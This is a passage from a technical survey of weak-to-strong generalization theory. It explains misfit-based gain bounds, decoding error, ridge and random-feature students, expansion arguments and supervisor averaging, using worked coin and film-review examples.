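The other two penalties come from limited data. With n labels, a head's average error on the training inputs differs from its true average by order 1/√n, for all heads in the class at once. The squared distance between the trained student and the ideal one is therefore at most of order 1/√n. Replacing the ideal student with the trained one uses the triangle inequality again, which applies to the distance rather than its square, so the penalty is of order n^(−1/4). This factor shrinks slowly, from 0.1 at 10,000 labels to 0.01 at 100 million.

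The theorem gives no values for the constants that multiply these terms, so we can't calculate a guaranteed gain by subtracting the penalties from a measured misfit. The molecule experiments give some idea of how large the penalties are, because they must add up to at least the misfit minus the gain. On Lipop, a dataset that measures how readily molecules dissolve in fat, that difference averaged between 0.04 and 0.17 for the eight supervisors, while the students' errors were between 1.1 and 1.2. On ESOL, which measures solubility in water, it was between 1.1 and 3.4, as large as the students' errors. Charikar and colleagues concluded from the negative limits in these experiments that the error terms are not negligible.

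### A sharper bound

A bound without unknown constants follows from the gain identity if the student again has unlimited data.

1. In terms of the misfit, the gain is M − 2⟨f, g − Pg⟩.
2. The unfitted part of the labels, g − Pg, is perpendicular to the span. Only the part of the target outside the span contributes to the average, so ⟨f, g − Pg⟩ = ⟨Qf, g − Pg⟩.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average product of two functions is at most the product of their lengths, here √ε and √M.

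Therefore

M − 2√(εM) ≤ gain ≤ M + 2√(εM)

**A gain is certain when the misfit M exceeds four times the decoding error ε**, because the lower limit is then positive. The interval is a special case of one that Li and Cai prove for someone who starts with a rough estimate of the target. The lower limit also holds for any convex class, with ε as the squared distance from the target to the class, because the angle at the student is then at least a right angle, which can only increase the gain.

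Suppose the target is u + 0.1uz, so ε = 0.01 for a student with features u and z. The table shows the worst supervisor for each value of the misfit. The student learns u in every row, with an error of 0.01.

| Misfit M | Worst supervisor's labels | Supervisor's error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | u + 0.1uz | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.03 | u + 0.17uz | 0.005 | −0.005 |
| 0.04 | u + 0.2uz | 0.01 | 0 |
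| 0.09 | u + 0.3uz | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.25 | u + 0.5uz | 0.16 | 0.15 |

A misfit of 0.09 guarantees a gain of at least 0.03, but a misfit of 0.03 does not guarantee any gain. The gain is smallest when the supervisor exaggerates only the part of the concept that the student cannot express, because much of the misfit is then correct information that the student has lost. If the supervisor instead gets the sign of that part wrong, giving the labels u − 0.3uz, the misfit is still 0.09 but the gain is 0.15, the upper limit.

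The first row, where the supervisor is perfect, shows the worst possible outcome for this target. No supervisor can make the student lose more than ε, so a small decoding error limits the loss even when it does not guarantee a gain.

The guaranteed gain, as a share of the misfit M, is 1 − 2√(ε/M). This is 50% when M is 16ε and 80% when M is 100ε.

This bound can guarantee a gain when the triangle inequality cannot. In the earlier example, the target is u + 0.3uz and the supervisor's error is 0.5z + 0.6t, with ε = 0.09 and a misfit of 0.45. The triangle inequality gives a penalty of 0.95, more than twice the misfit, partly because the penalty grows with the inherited error 0.5z, which cancels out of the gain. This bound guarantees a gain of 0.05, and the actual gain is 0.27.

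The actual gain is much larger because this supervisor is far from the worst case. Its error outside the span, 0.6t, is uncorrelated with the missing part of the concept, 0.3uz. Whenever this holds, the gain is exactly M − 2ε, so nonlinearity reduces it by an amount proportional to ε instead of √ε.

For yes/no questions, the bound can guarantee a gain only if the concept is close enough to linear. If the supervisor's labels are +1 or −1, a head that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1 on them, so the misfit M cannot exceed 1. The condition M > 4ε can then hold only if ε is below 0.25. The concept "both coins show +1" has an ε of exactly 0.25, so the bound cannot guarantee a gain for it, even though a linear boundary separates the two classes perfectly.

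Below that limit, the guarantee can be substantial. Suppose a ±1 concept has ε = 0.05 and the supervisor mislabels a random 10% of inputs, independently of the student's features and the concept. The supervisor's squared error is 0.4 and the misfit is 0.392. The bound guarantees a gain of 0.112, and the actual gain is 0.312.

### Two worlds that look the same

The misfit can be measured without knowing the true target, but ε depends on that target. Li and Cai use two possible targets and two supervisors to show that unlabelled data cannot make up for not knowing it. The student again has the features u and z but no access to t.

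The first supervisor's labels are 2u + z + t, and the second's are −2u + z − t. The student learns 2u + z from the first and −2u + z from the second, with a misfit of 1 in both cases. The target is either 0.5u + t or its negative.

| | If the target is 0.5u + t | If the target is −0.5u − t |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Error of the student it trains | 4.25 | 8.25 |
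| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Second supervisor's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of the student it trains | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain | 3 | −1 |

The two worlds have the same inputs, labels and trained students, including any students trained on mixtures of the two supervisors' labels.

The student could beat its supervisor in both worlds, since a head trained on true labels has an error of 1, lower than either supervisor's. Knowing ε does not distinguish the worlds either, because it is 1 in both. With M = 1 and ε = 1, the bound allows any gain from −1 to 3, and the two worlds attain these two extremes.

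The choice of supervisor is equally uncertain. The best mixture puts 5/8 of its weight on the first supervisor in one world and 5/8 on the second in the other. Without true labels, equal weights are the safest choice. They give the student an error of 2.25 in both worlds, compared with 2 for the best mixture.

Li and Cai also consider what happens if we know how the supervisors learned. Let the target be either u + t + 2z or u + t − 2z. One supervisor has only the feature u and the other only t. Each is the best possible fit to the true labels, so their outputs are u and t, and both have an error of 5 for either target. The student has a single feature, u − t + 2z, with ε = 10/3 for either target. Training it on the first supervisor's labels gives a gain of 1/6 if the target is u + t + 2z and −2.5 if it is u + t − 2z. Neither supervisor's output depends on z, so we can't determine the sign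 of z's contribution from their outputs.

An upper limit on ε from another source would help. For example, linear probes on closely related concepts might never have left an error above 0.02. If the same limit held for the new concept, any misfit above 0.08 would guarantee a gain. But we would be assuming that the limit holds for the new concept, and agreement among supervisors cannot confirm it.

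### How many true labels settle the question

One way to check the condition M > 4ε is to train a probe on true labels and measure ε. With thousands of features, fitting the probe may take many labels, and the result may still be inconclusive because the condition allows for the worst possible supervisor. Estimating the gain directly takes fewer labels. The estimate is the misfit minus twice the average, over a random sample of inputs, of the true answer times the unfitted part of the supervisor's label.

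In the first pair of worlds, the unfitted part of the first supervisor's label is t. Its product with the true answer is always 0.5 or 1.5 in one world and −0.5 or −1.5 in the other, so a single true label is enough to distinguish the two worlds. Usually there are more than two possible targets and the products vary in sign, so estimating their average takes more labels.

Li and Cai give a sufficient number. To get the signs of the gains right for m supervisors at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough that

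n > (8τ²/γ²) log(2m/δ)

where γ is the distance of the closest gain from zero and τ measures the spread of the products. If the products lie between −1 and 1, we can take τ = 1. For one supervisor with a gain of 0.1 in either direction, about 3,000 true labels then give the right sign with 95% probability. For 100 supervisors the number is about 6,600, and for one supervisor with a gain of 0.01 it is about 300,000. The number of features does not appear in the formula.

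With noisy true labels, no method can avoid the 1/γ² growth in the worst case. The dependence on the number of supervisors, m, varies more. It disappears if all the supervisors leave the same part unfitted, because one estimate then works for all of them.

Those labels could also train the student directly. Li and Cai compare the two uses in a model with normally distributed features and a linearly decodable target. Using the true labels to choose a mixture of weak supervisors works better than training the student on those labels alone when there are few labels relative to the number of directions in which the target varies, and when the best mixture already captures most of the target.

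The true labels may contain random noise, but they must be right on average for each kind of input. If the people who provide them share a systematic mistake, it biases the estimate, and collecting more labels does not remove the bias.

### Ridge heads and random features

The same check works for a ridge head. The gain is then the average of g², minus the average of s², minus twice the average of f(g − s). Only the last term requires true labels.

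For a ridge head, adding a part outside the span to a linearly decodable concept lowers the gain by exactly the decoding error ε, provided the supervisor's error stays the same. This follows from Li and Cai's formula for any linear training rule whose outputs stay in the span, which gives the student's error as ε plus a second term. For ridge heads, the second term depends only on the supervisor's error and the part of the target inside the span. The same holds for gradient descent that starts from zero and stops early. The earlier bounds contain √ε only because they start from the misfit, which combines the error the student removed with the part of the target it lost.

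With a ridge head, however, even exact linearity may not guarantee a gain. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a supervisor and a student that both use ridge regression on the same features, with a target that is exactly linear in them (ε = 0). The supervisor trains on noisy true labels. As the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion, the student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was smaller than optimal, whatever penalty the student uses. The student's penalty then makes up for the regularization the supervisor lacked.

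Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, allow part of the target to lie outside the student's span. Both models are ridge regressions on a finite number of random nonlinear features. They derive a formula that closely approximates the student's total error, rather than adding a penalty for ε to an existing guarantee. They then use the formula to study how fast the error falls as the data grows, assuming that the target's components shrink according to a power law.

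The answer again depends on how well the supervisor was tuned. If it was tuned optimally, the student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's. If it was tuned badly and most of its error comes from noise in its training data, a student with the right penalty and number of features always achieves a faster rate. If most of the error instead comes from the supervisor being too constrained to fit the target, the student achieves a faster rate only in some settings. In the most favourable cases, the student's error falls as fast as any method could guarantee for such targets, even though the supervisor's error never approaches zero. This would be impossible with a fixed decoding error ε, because the student's error could not fall below ε. The number of features therefore has to grow with the data, so that the part of the target outside their span keeps shrinking.

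Stopping training early has a similar effect to leaving part of the target outside the span. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) breaks a general target into components of increasing degree, and the student learns the low-degree components first. In one of the regimes the paper analyses, whether the student beats its supervisor depends on the size of the higher-degree components, which the student has not yet learned when training stops.

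## What happens when the student can also represent the supervisor's errors?

A linear head trained on the supervisor's labels learns Pg = Pf + Pe. With few labels, the head's weights also vary from one sample to the next. More labels remove that variation but not the inherited error Pe. In the first coin example, the student learns u + 0.5z instead of u, so its error settles at 0.25 as the number of labels grows.

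Noise in the supervisor's labels that is independent of the input averages out because it is uncorrelated with every feature, but mistakes that depend on the input in a way the student's features can express do not average out.

A less accurate supervisor can therefore produce a better student. A supervisor with error 0.1z + 2t is far less accurate than one with error 0.5z, but its student's squared error is 0.01 instead of 0.25. Li and Cai prove that combining several supervisors to minimise their combined error can leave the student with a squared inherited error that exceeds the best achievable value by an arbitrarily large factor.

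If the supervisor's labels lie entirely in the span of the student's features, the student reproduces them exactly and gains nothing, whatever the target is. This happens whenever the supervisor is a linear head on some of those features.

### Enlarging the head

Adding features can make a nonlinear concept linearly decodable, but it can also make the supervisor's errors linearly decodable. Suppose again that the target is u + 0.3uz and the supervisor's error is 0.5z + 0.6t, so the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.61.

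| Student's features | Student learns | Decoding error ε | Squared inherited error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | u | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| u, z | u + 0.5z | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| u, z, uz | u + 0.5z + 0.3uz | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| u, z, uz, t | u + 0.5z + 0.3uz + 0.6t | 0 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |

Adding the feature uz to a student that has u and z makes the concept exactly linearly decodable and raises the gain from 0.27 to 0.36. Adding t as well lets the student express the rest of the supervisor's error, and the gain disappears. The best of the four students has only the feature u, so it misses a small part of the concept but cannot copy either of the supervisor's mistakes.

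The gain identity gives a general rule. Adding a feature φ that has length one and is perpendicular to the existing features changes the student's error by

⟨e, φ⟩² − ⟨f, φ⟩²

The new feature helps only if the truth depends on it more than the supervisor's error does. For uz the change is 0 − 0.09, and for t it is 0.36 − 0. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone which features will help, because they contain only the sum of truth and error. With unlimited true labels, by contrast, a larger span never does harm.

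A wide enough layer of random nonlinear features can express almost any function of the input, so a student built on it can linearly decode nearly every concept and also nearly every mistake its supervisor makes. The student is still guaranteed to do no worse than its supervisor, but with full training and unlimited labels, the guaranteed gain is close to zero.

### Errors on shared features

The supervisor and student usually have different features that partly overlap. In *Discrepancies are Virtue*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated how much of the supervisor's error the student inherits in this case. Both models are linear heads on frozen features. The supervisor trains on n true labels with random noise of variance σ², and the student trains on N labels from the supervisor. The target is almost linear in both sets of features, so nearly all of the supervisor's error comes from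 fitting the label noise.

Let d_w be the number of directions in the supervisor's features and d_s the number in the student's. The overlap k is zero if the two sets of directions are perpendicular, and equals the smaller of d_w and d_s if one set contains the other. For normally distributed features, the noise contributes

σ²d_w / (n − d_w − 1)

to the supervisor's error, and

σ²[k + (d_s/N)(d_w − k)] / (n − d_w − 1)

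to the student's. N does not appear next to the first k, so the student inherits the error on shared directions in full, however many labels it gets. Error from the supervisor's other directions looks like random noise to the student and shrinks as N grows.

If the supervisor has 200 directions, the student has 100, and there are 2,000 labels, the student has about 10% of the supervisor's noise error when they share 10 directions and 48% when they share 90. Unlimited labels would lower these figures only to 5% and 45%. If the student's features include all of the supervisor's directions, the student has all of the supervisor's noise error, regardless of the number of labels.

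Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's brand from a photograph. The supervisor uses the car's design, which is complicated, and the student uses the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about the design are almost unrelated to the logo, so they average out when the student trains.

In simulations with 100 and 200 directions, the student beat its supervisor at both overlaps. It also beat a copy of itself trained directly on the supervisor's small set of true labels, but only at an overlap of 10. When the researchers reduced the label noise until it no longer dominated, the student sometimes failed to beat the supervisor. The formula covers only error that would change if the supervisor trained on a fresh sample. The paper proves only that the student's systematic error is at most the supervisor's plus the student's own decoding error.

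### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian argument suggests that stronger students are more likely to imitate the supervisor. Suppose training amounts to weighing hypotheses about where the labels come from. A strong student's hypotheses might include both "the truth, with occasional random mistakes" and "whatever this supervisor would say". The second predicts the labels better, so with enough labels the student should come to favor it.

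For example, suppose the supervisor is wrong on 10% of inputs in a predictable way. The truth hypothesis gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 and each wrong label 0.1, while the imitation hypothesis gives every label a probability of 1. After 100 labels, 10 of them wrong, the evidence favours imitation by a factor of about 10¹⁴. This would outweigh even a pre-trained prior that made the truth a trillion times more probable than imitation. With that prior, the truth would still be about 87,000 times more probable after 50 labels, 5 of them wrong, but imitation would overtake it at around 85 labels and be about 130 times more probable after 100.

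The student may avoid copying the supervisor's errors if it cannot represent a hypothesis that reproduces them. Suppose the supervisor answers honestly 90% of the time and misleadingly the rest, at random. A student that can represent only complete honesty or complete dishonesty will learn honesty, because it fits the labels better. But this is the same protection as having errors outside the span, and a stronger student might be able to represent the mixture.

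Giving each label less weight only delays the switch to imitating the supervisor. At a tenth of the weight, the switch happens after about 850 labels instead of 85. Limiting the total weight of all the labels would prevent it.

The objection holds in the limit of unlimited labels and unrestricted training, where a linear head also copies everything it can represent. However, several theorems prove gains for students that could imitate their supervisors perfectly, and in each case something keeps training from reaching that limit.

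### How strongly the features express a concept

Multiplying a feature by a constant does not change the span, because the head can compensate with a larger or smaller weight. But the feature's scale affects what the head learns when training penalises large weights or stops early. If a feature represents an independent coin at scale c, a ridge head with penalty λ keeps a fraction c²/(c² + λ) of the labels' dependence on that coin. Gradient descent with small steps from zero weights learns a fraction 1 − exp(−c²t) of that dependence by time t.

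The table compares three students with the same span. The target is u, and the supervisor's labels are u + 0.5z, with an error of 0.25.

| Student's features | Error after full training | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | Stopped at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and z | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| u and 0.1z | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1u and z | 0.25 | 1.03 | 1.15 |

With full training and no penalty, all three copy the supervisor exactly. With a penalty or early stopping, the student that expresses z weakly loses most of the error while keeping most of the truth. The student that expresses u weakly does the reverse and ends up with over four times its supervisor's error, although the concept is exactly linearly decodable. **When training is limited in this way, the outcome depends on how strongly the features express the truth and the error, as well as on whether they express them at all.**

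In the ridge regression model that Moniri and Hassani studied, a student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small. Both models use the same features, all equally strong, so an unpenalised student with more labels than features would copy its supervisor. The extra noise that the supervisor fitted takes the place of error outside the span.

The coins show why the supervisor must be badly tuned for the student to improve on it. In the earlier ridge example, shrinking the labels u + 0.5z by a fifth reduced the student's error. But if the supervisor has already shrunk its output to 0.8u + 0.4z, shrinking both terms further by the same factor raises the error. In Moniri and Hassani's model, the supervisor's best penalty is the noise variance times the ratio of features to labels, which is 0.25 for 500 features, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1. If the supervisor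 used a smaller penalty, a student with more labels than features can improve on it with any sufficiently small penalty. A student with fewer labels than features has already lost part of the signal. It can improve on the supervisor only if its penalty falls between two positive limits, and against some supervisors no penalty works.

Moniri and Hassani also studied a student whose penalty is lighter along one direction, which they treat as learned in pre-training. The lighter penalty is equivalent to making that feature stronger. If the direction is close enough to the target's, the student can beat even an optimally tuned supervisor. In the coins example, a student with features u and 0.1z and a penalty of 0.01 is trained on the labels 0.8u + 0.4z and learns about 0.79u + 0.2z, which reduces the error from 0.20 to 0.08.

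**Early stopping.** *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so each network is a linear head on random features. The supervisor has the best possible head for its features, and its only weakness is having too few of them, while the student has far more.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* analyses the same setup with an infinitely wide student, which can represent all of its supervisor's errors. The paper splits the student's error into the part of the truth it has not yet learned, which shrinks during training, and the error it has copied from the supervisor, which grows. If training continues forever, the student's error ends up equal to the supervisor's.

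In this case, the gain comes from the order in which the student learns, rather than from supervisor error lying outside the span of its features. Gradient descent first learns the directions that the features express strongly, which here are simple functions of the input. For inputs with d dimensions, learning a quadratic component takes about d times as long as learning a linear one. Much of the supervisor's error lies in more complex components, so if training stops once the student has learned a simple target, the student will not have learned most of that error.

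The possible gain is large but limited. For a target with a mean square of 1, Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error is at least three quarters of the square of the supervisor's error. If the supervisor's error is 0.1, the student's cannot be below 0.0075. For a target of a single degree of complexity, the later paper derives a stopping time at which the student's error is within a constant factor of this limit. That time depends on the target's degree and the supervisor's error, so choosing it requires knowing or estimating both. If the target mixes simple and complex components, they can require incompatible stopping times. By the time the student has learned the complex part, it may have copied too much of the supervisor's error.

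### Too few labels to copy everything

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* removes every difference between the supervisor and the student except their training data. Both are linear models on the same p features, trained with no penalty and no early stopping. When many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, both models use the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

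If the student has at least p labels, it copies the supervisor exactly and gains nothing. If it has m < p labels, it keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights that lies in the m-dimensional space spanned by its training inputs. The shortage of labels therefore filters out some of the error that the student could otherwise represent. On average, the fractions it keeps of the p directions add up to m. It keeps more of the directions in which the inputs vary more, but never all of any direction.

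This filter depends on the inputs varying more in some directions than in others. If they vary equally in all directions, the student keeps the same fraction, m/p, of the truth and of the supervisor's error. Its expected error is then a weighted average of the supervisor's error and the error of always outputting 0, so it can improve only on a supervisor that does worse than that. If the variation is unequal, the student can keep a larger or smaller fraction of the truth than of the error, depending on m.

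The paper tests this in simulations with 400 features and a supervisor trained on 200 noisy labels. In one setting, the student did worse than its supervisor when trained on fewer than about 17 labels and better with more, though the gain shrank towards zero as the number of labels approached 400. In another, with noisier labels and variances that fell off more steeply, the student did better than its supervisor with one or two labels, worse with 3 to 29, and better again with more.

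The paper also considers models with separate sets of random features. Suppose the inputs have 400 dimensions, 20 of which carry the signal, and the supervisor has 16 random features and the student 320. The paper's formulas predict a gain with about 45 to 143 labels, no gain with about 143 to 650, and a gain again above about 650. In this last range, the gain no longer depends on a shortage of labels. A student with 320 features cannot represent every linear function of the 400 input dimensions, so part of the supervisor's error stays outside the span of its features.

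*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves a more extreme result for yes/no labels. The student has all of the supervisor's features and more, so its head could reproduce the supervisor's predictions exactly, including the errors. The correct answer depends on the sign of the input's component along a single direction, which stands out more in the student's features than in the supervisor's. The supervisor trains on few true labels and does barely better than guessing. The student then trains on many more labels from the supervisor, though still fewer than it has features. As the problem grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if the number of these labels grows fast enough, and 50% if it grows too slowly.

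The student's accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(s)/π

where s is the strength of the true signal in its output relative to everything else. A ratio of 0.1 gives 53% accuracy, and a ratio of 10 gives 97%. The supervisor's labels contain a faint trace of the true direction among many errors. Because the student's features express that direction strongly, training amplifies the trace more than the errors, and this amplification takes the place of error outside the span. If supervisor and student have identical features, the theorem no longer gives a gain over a supervisor that is only guessing.

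Rounding the labels to yes or no does not cause this gain. Wu and Sahai note that training on the supervisor's numerical scores would change only constants in their results. The student can also still learn to imitate its supervisor from rounded labels. For normally distributed features, the best linear fit to the sign of a weighted sum is a multiple of that sum, so with unlimited labels the student would give the same yes/no answers as its supervisor. Wu and Sahai expect this imitation once the labels far outnumber the features. The near-perfect accuracy also depends on the true direction lining up with one of the features' main axes, which they consider rare in practice. Otherwise, more labels would move the student from one intermediate level of accuracy to another.

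They also expect imitation with fewer labels than features if the student's features express the supervisor's mistaken direction at an intermediate strength. Errors that come from a small training set or too few features may well be scattered over many weak directions, as these theorems require. A widely shared misconception is different, because pre-training text repeats it, and there is some evidence that language models encode people's opinions. If the student's features express the misconception as strongly as the truth, a penalty or early stopping will shrink both by the same proportion, and if they express it more strongly, the truth will shrink by a larger proportion.

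## Which guarantees do not assume linear decodability?

Three lines of work prove results without assuming that the concept is a linear function of the student's features. They rely instead on where the supervisor's mistakes fall among similar inputs, on how mistakes vary between supervisors, or on the student having learned the concept in pre-training.

### Correctly labelled neighbours

Suppose a program labels film reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". It mislabels "an incredible waste of two hours" but gets the paraphrase "a horrible waste of two hours" right. A student model that gives both sentences the same label must disagree with the program on one of them. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) turns this observation into a bound on the student's error.

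Each input has a set of neighbours, such as its paraphrases. A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all its neighbours the same answer. The bound applies to each true answer separately, so we consider only the negative reviews here.

Expansion measures how closely the correct and incorrect labels are mixed. The definition covers sets of correctly labelled reviews, of at least a chosen size q, on which some student in the class could be both right and robust. The data has expansion c if, for every such set containing a share v of all correctly labelled reviews, the set's neighbours include at least a share cv of the mislabelled reviews.

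If the student is right and robust on a correctly labelled review, it is also right on that review's mislabelled neighbours, so it corrects at least a share cv of the supervisor's mistakes. Let α be the share of labels that are wrong (below one half), D the share on which the student disagrees with the supervisor, and r the share of reviews at which the student is not robust. Then

student's error ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αr] / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c/(1 − α + cα)

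as long as the student disagrees with the supervisor or fails to be robust on at most 1 − q − α of the reviews. The student's class need not be convex or contain the target.

For example, suppose the negative reviews come in 100 groups of ten paraphrases, and the program labels nine in each group correctly and one incorrectly. A robust student gives the same answer to every paraphrase in a group. Answering "negative" contradicts one label and answering "positive" contradicts nine, so the robust student that best fits the labels answers "negative" for every group. It disagrees with 10% of the labels and makes no mistakes on these reviews.

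A less well trained student might answer "positive" in two groups. It then disagrees with 98 + 18 = 116 of the 1,000 labels. With c = 1 and r = 0, the bound is (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8 = 2%, which equals the student's error.

Correct labels no longer outvote the mistakes if the same number of mistakes fill whole groups. Suppose the program mislabels every review in ten groups and none in the rest. It is still 90% accurate, but a robust student can now copy all its mistakes. No mislabelled review has a correctly labelled neighbour, so c is 0 and no gain is guaranteed.

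A student that isn't robust can copy the mistakes even when they are scattered. One that looks only for the words "incredible" and "horrible" fits every label in the original example perfectly. **The guarantee therefore requires that the student cannot fit the supervisor's errors and stay robust.**

Perfect robustness is a strong assumption for a neural network. Lang and colleagues also prove a version for students that give most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours. This version requires the data to still have expansion after a small fraction of the links between neighbours is removed. In the groups of ten, only about a tenth of a correctly labelled review's links lead to a mislabelled review, so the student's inconsistency must stay below about a tenth.

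Lang and colleagues tested the theory on real film reviews, where the supervisor was a similar two-word rule. The student was a linear head on frozen features from SentenceBERT, a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Language models generated the paraphrases. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs.

| True answer | Supervisor's error | Expansion c | Disagreement D | Bound | Student's error |
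|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The bounds correctly predicted a gain over the rule on negative reviews and guaranteed none on positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse. Both match the formula with r = 0, which assumes a perfectly robust student. If the student were not robust on about a quarter of the negative reviews, the error bound for negative reviews would rise to the rule's 11%.

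The rule did not label reviews that contained neither word. The student still misclassified at most 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones, and a second theorem gave limits of 37% and 33%.

Neither expansion nor linear decodability implies the other. Suppose the concept is uz and the student can see the coins u and z. The supervisor gives the wrong answer whenever two hidden coins both show −1, which is 25% of the time. If inputs with the same u and z count as neighbours, the supervisor labels three quarters of each neighbourhood correctly. A student that can compute any function of u and z will learn uz perfectly, although uz is not linearly decodable from u and z. This is an instance of a 1998 result by Blum and Mitchell, which Lang and colleagues recover as a special case with c = 1.

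A student limited to linear boundaries gains nothing here. Its best rule is wrong on 25% of inputs and disagrees with 37.5% of the labels, so the bound on its error is (0.375 − 0.25)/0.5 = 25%, the same as the supervisor's error. The theorem does not assume that the student can represent the concept, but a student that can't will disagree with the labels too often for the bound to help.

Conversely, suppose the concept is u, and the supervisor labels an input "yes" only if u and at least one of two other visible coins show +1. A linear boundary can reproduce these labels exactly, including the mistakes. Under the same definition of neighbours, no mislabelled input has a correctly labelled neighbour, so there is no expansion even though the concept is linearly decodable.

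Expansion is also hard to verify in a language model. Verifying it requires true labels to identify the supervisor's errors, a way to generate realistic neighbours, and a search for the set that expands least. Nobody knows an efficient way to check every possible set, and Lang and colleagues used a heuristic that could miss the worst one.

### The average supervisor

Xu and colleagues derived a relation between misfit and gain that holds for any class of students, convex or not. They treat the supervisor as random, because training it on a different sample would have produced different labels. Let s be the student and ḡ the average of the labels over all supervisors that could have led to s. For squared error, the argument has three steps.

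1. For any three functions f, g and s, expanding the squares gives gain = M + 2⟨f − s, s − g⟩.
2. The target f is fixed, and the supervisors being averaged all led to the same s. The average gain is therefore the average of M + 2⟨f − s, s − ḡ⟩.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average gain is at least the average misfit minus 2‖f − s‖‖s − ḡ‖, where both lengths now include an average over students.

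If the student matches the average supervisor, s = ḡ, the last term is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Such a student keeps what the possible supervisors share and drops what varies between them.

This can happen even when the concept is not linearly decodable. Suppose the target is uz and the supervisors' labels are au + bt, where a and b are each 0.5 or −0.5 at random. A linear head on u and z learns au. Since b is equally likely to be positive or negative, au is also the average supervisor. The error falls from 1.5 to 1.25, a gain equal to the misfit of 0.25, even though the student has learned nothing about uz.

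If the supervisors have learned the concept, the student must be able to express it. Suppose their labels are uz + bt. The average supervisor is uz, but the linear head outputs 0, so the condition fails and the gain is −0.75. A linear head can match the average supervisor only if what the supervisors' labels have in common is linearly decodable.

Averaging also doesn't remove mistakes that all the supervisors share. If every supervisor's labels contain 0.5z, so does ḡ, and a student that matches ḡ makes the same mistake. If there is only one possible supervisor, ḡ is just that supervisor's labels, and the student gains nothing by matching them.

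Xu and colleagues prove that a student can approach the average supervisor ḡ in one ridge regression model. The supervisor is a linear function of d inputs, and its weights vary randomly, with variance B, around a fixed average. The student has many more than d random features but trains on only γd labels, where γ is below 1. As d and the number of features grow, the student approaches ḡ and the misfit approaches B(1 − γ), so the gain also approaches B(1 − γ), which is 0.6 when B = 1 and γ = 0.4.

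This example shows less than it seems to, because the student beats its supervisor but still does worse than always outputting 0. The theorem caps the total size of the average weights as d grows, so what the supervisors have in common makes up a vanishing share of their labels. In the limit, the labels are uncorrelated with the truth. The supervisor's error exceeds that of always outputting 0 by B, and the student's exceeds it by γB. The student improves on the supervisor by copying less noise.

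In a test on language models, Xu and colleagues trained students on the averaged predictions of several supervisors. These students had a lower test loss than students of individual supervisors. The improvement came mainly from reduced variance, but most of the loss came from bias, the part that does not depend on the training sample.

The condition s = ḡ neither implies linear decodability nor follows from it. In the first coin example, with the single set of labels u + 0.5z + t, the projection theorem gives a gain of 1, while this bound guarantees only that the gain is at least 0. The condition is also at least as hard to check as linear decodability, because ḡ depends on every supervisor that could have produced the student. Xu and colleagues note that ḡ is generally impossible to compute directly, and an average of a few supervisors only approximates it.

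### Concepts the student already has

*A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the strong model can already answer in the desired way and only needs to be told which way that is. In one experiment, a small model, Falcon 7B, teaches a strong model to talk like a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon 7B answers in pirate style but names John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. The strong model should copy the style but not the mistake.

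The mathematical model treats the strong model as a mixture of K concepts. Under concept k, which has prior probability p_k, the answer to input x is β_k·x plus noise, where β_k is a vector of weights. These vectors are perpendicular to each other and have length one. The target concept, β*, is one of them, and the supervisor answers using a distorted version of it, β′.

Naive fine-tuning fits the supervisor's labels while a penalty of strength η pulls the student back towards the strong model's original average answer. With unlimited labels, the result is a weighted average of the two, and Somerstep and colleagues prove that its error is at least

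(supervisor's error)/(1 + η)² + η²(original model's error)/(1 + η)²

plus a term that is never negative. If both the supervisor and the original model are biased, no choice of η removes the error.

The theorem shows that naive fine-tuning can't reach the target, but the student can still improve on the supervisor. Suppose the strong model has two equally likely concepts, and the supervisor's weights are β′ = 0.8β* + 0.6n, where n is perpendicular to both concepts. Measured as squared distance between weights, the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the original model's is 0.50. With the best penalty, the student's error is 0.27, lower than both.

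Refinement improves the labels before training. In its idealised form, it replaces the supervisor's labels with the closest weighted average of the K concepts' answers. In the example, that average is 0.9 of the target and 0.1 of the other concept, with an error of 0.02. The geometry is the same as in the projection theorem, with the concepts' answers in place of features. The target lies in the class of weighted averages by assumption, and the class is so small that most of the supervisor's error lies outside it.

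Nobody can read the separate concepts out of a real language model, so Somerstep and colleagues use prompting instead. They show the strong model m weakly labelled examples followed by a new question, record its answer, and fine-tune it on many such answers. If the model treats the examples as independent evidence about which concept is in use, the error after training on n refined labels is at most a constant times

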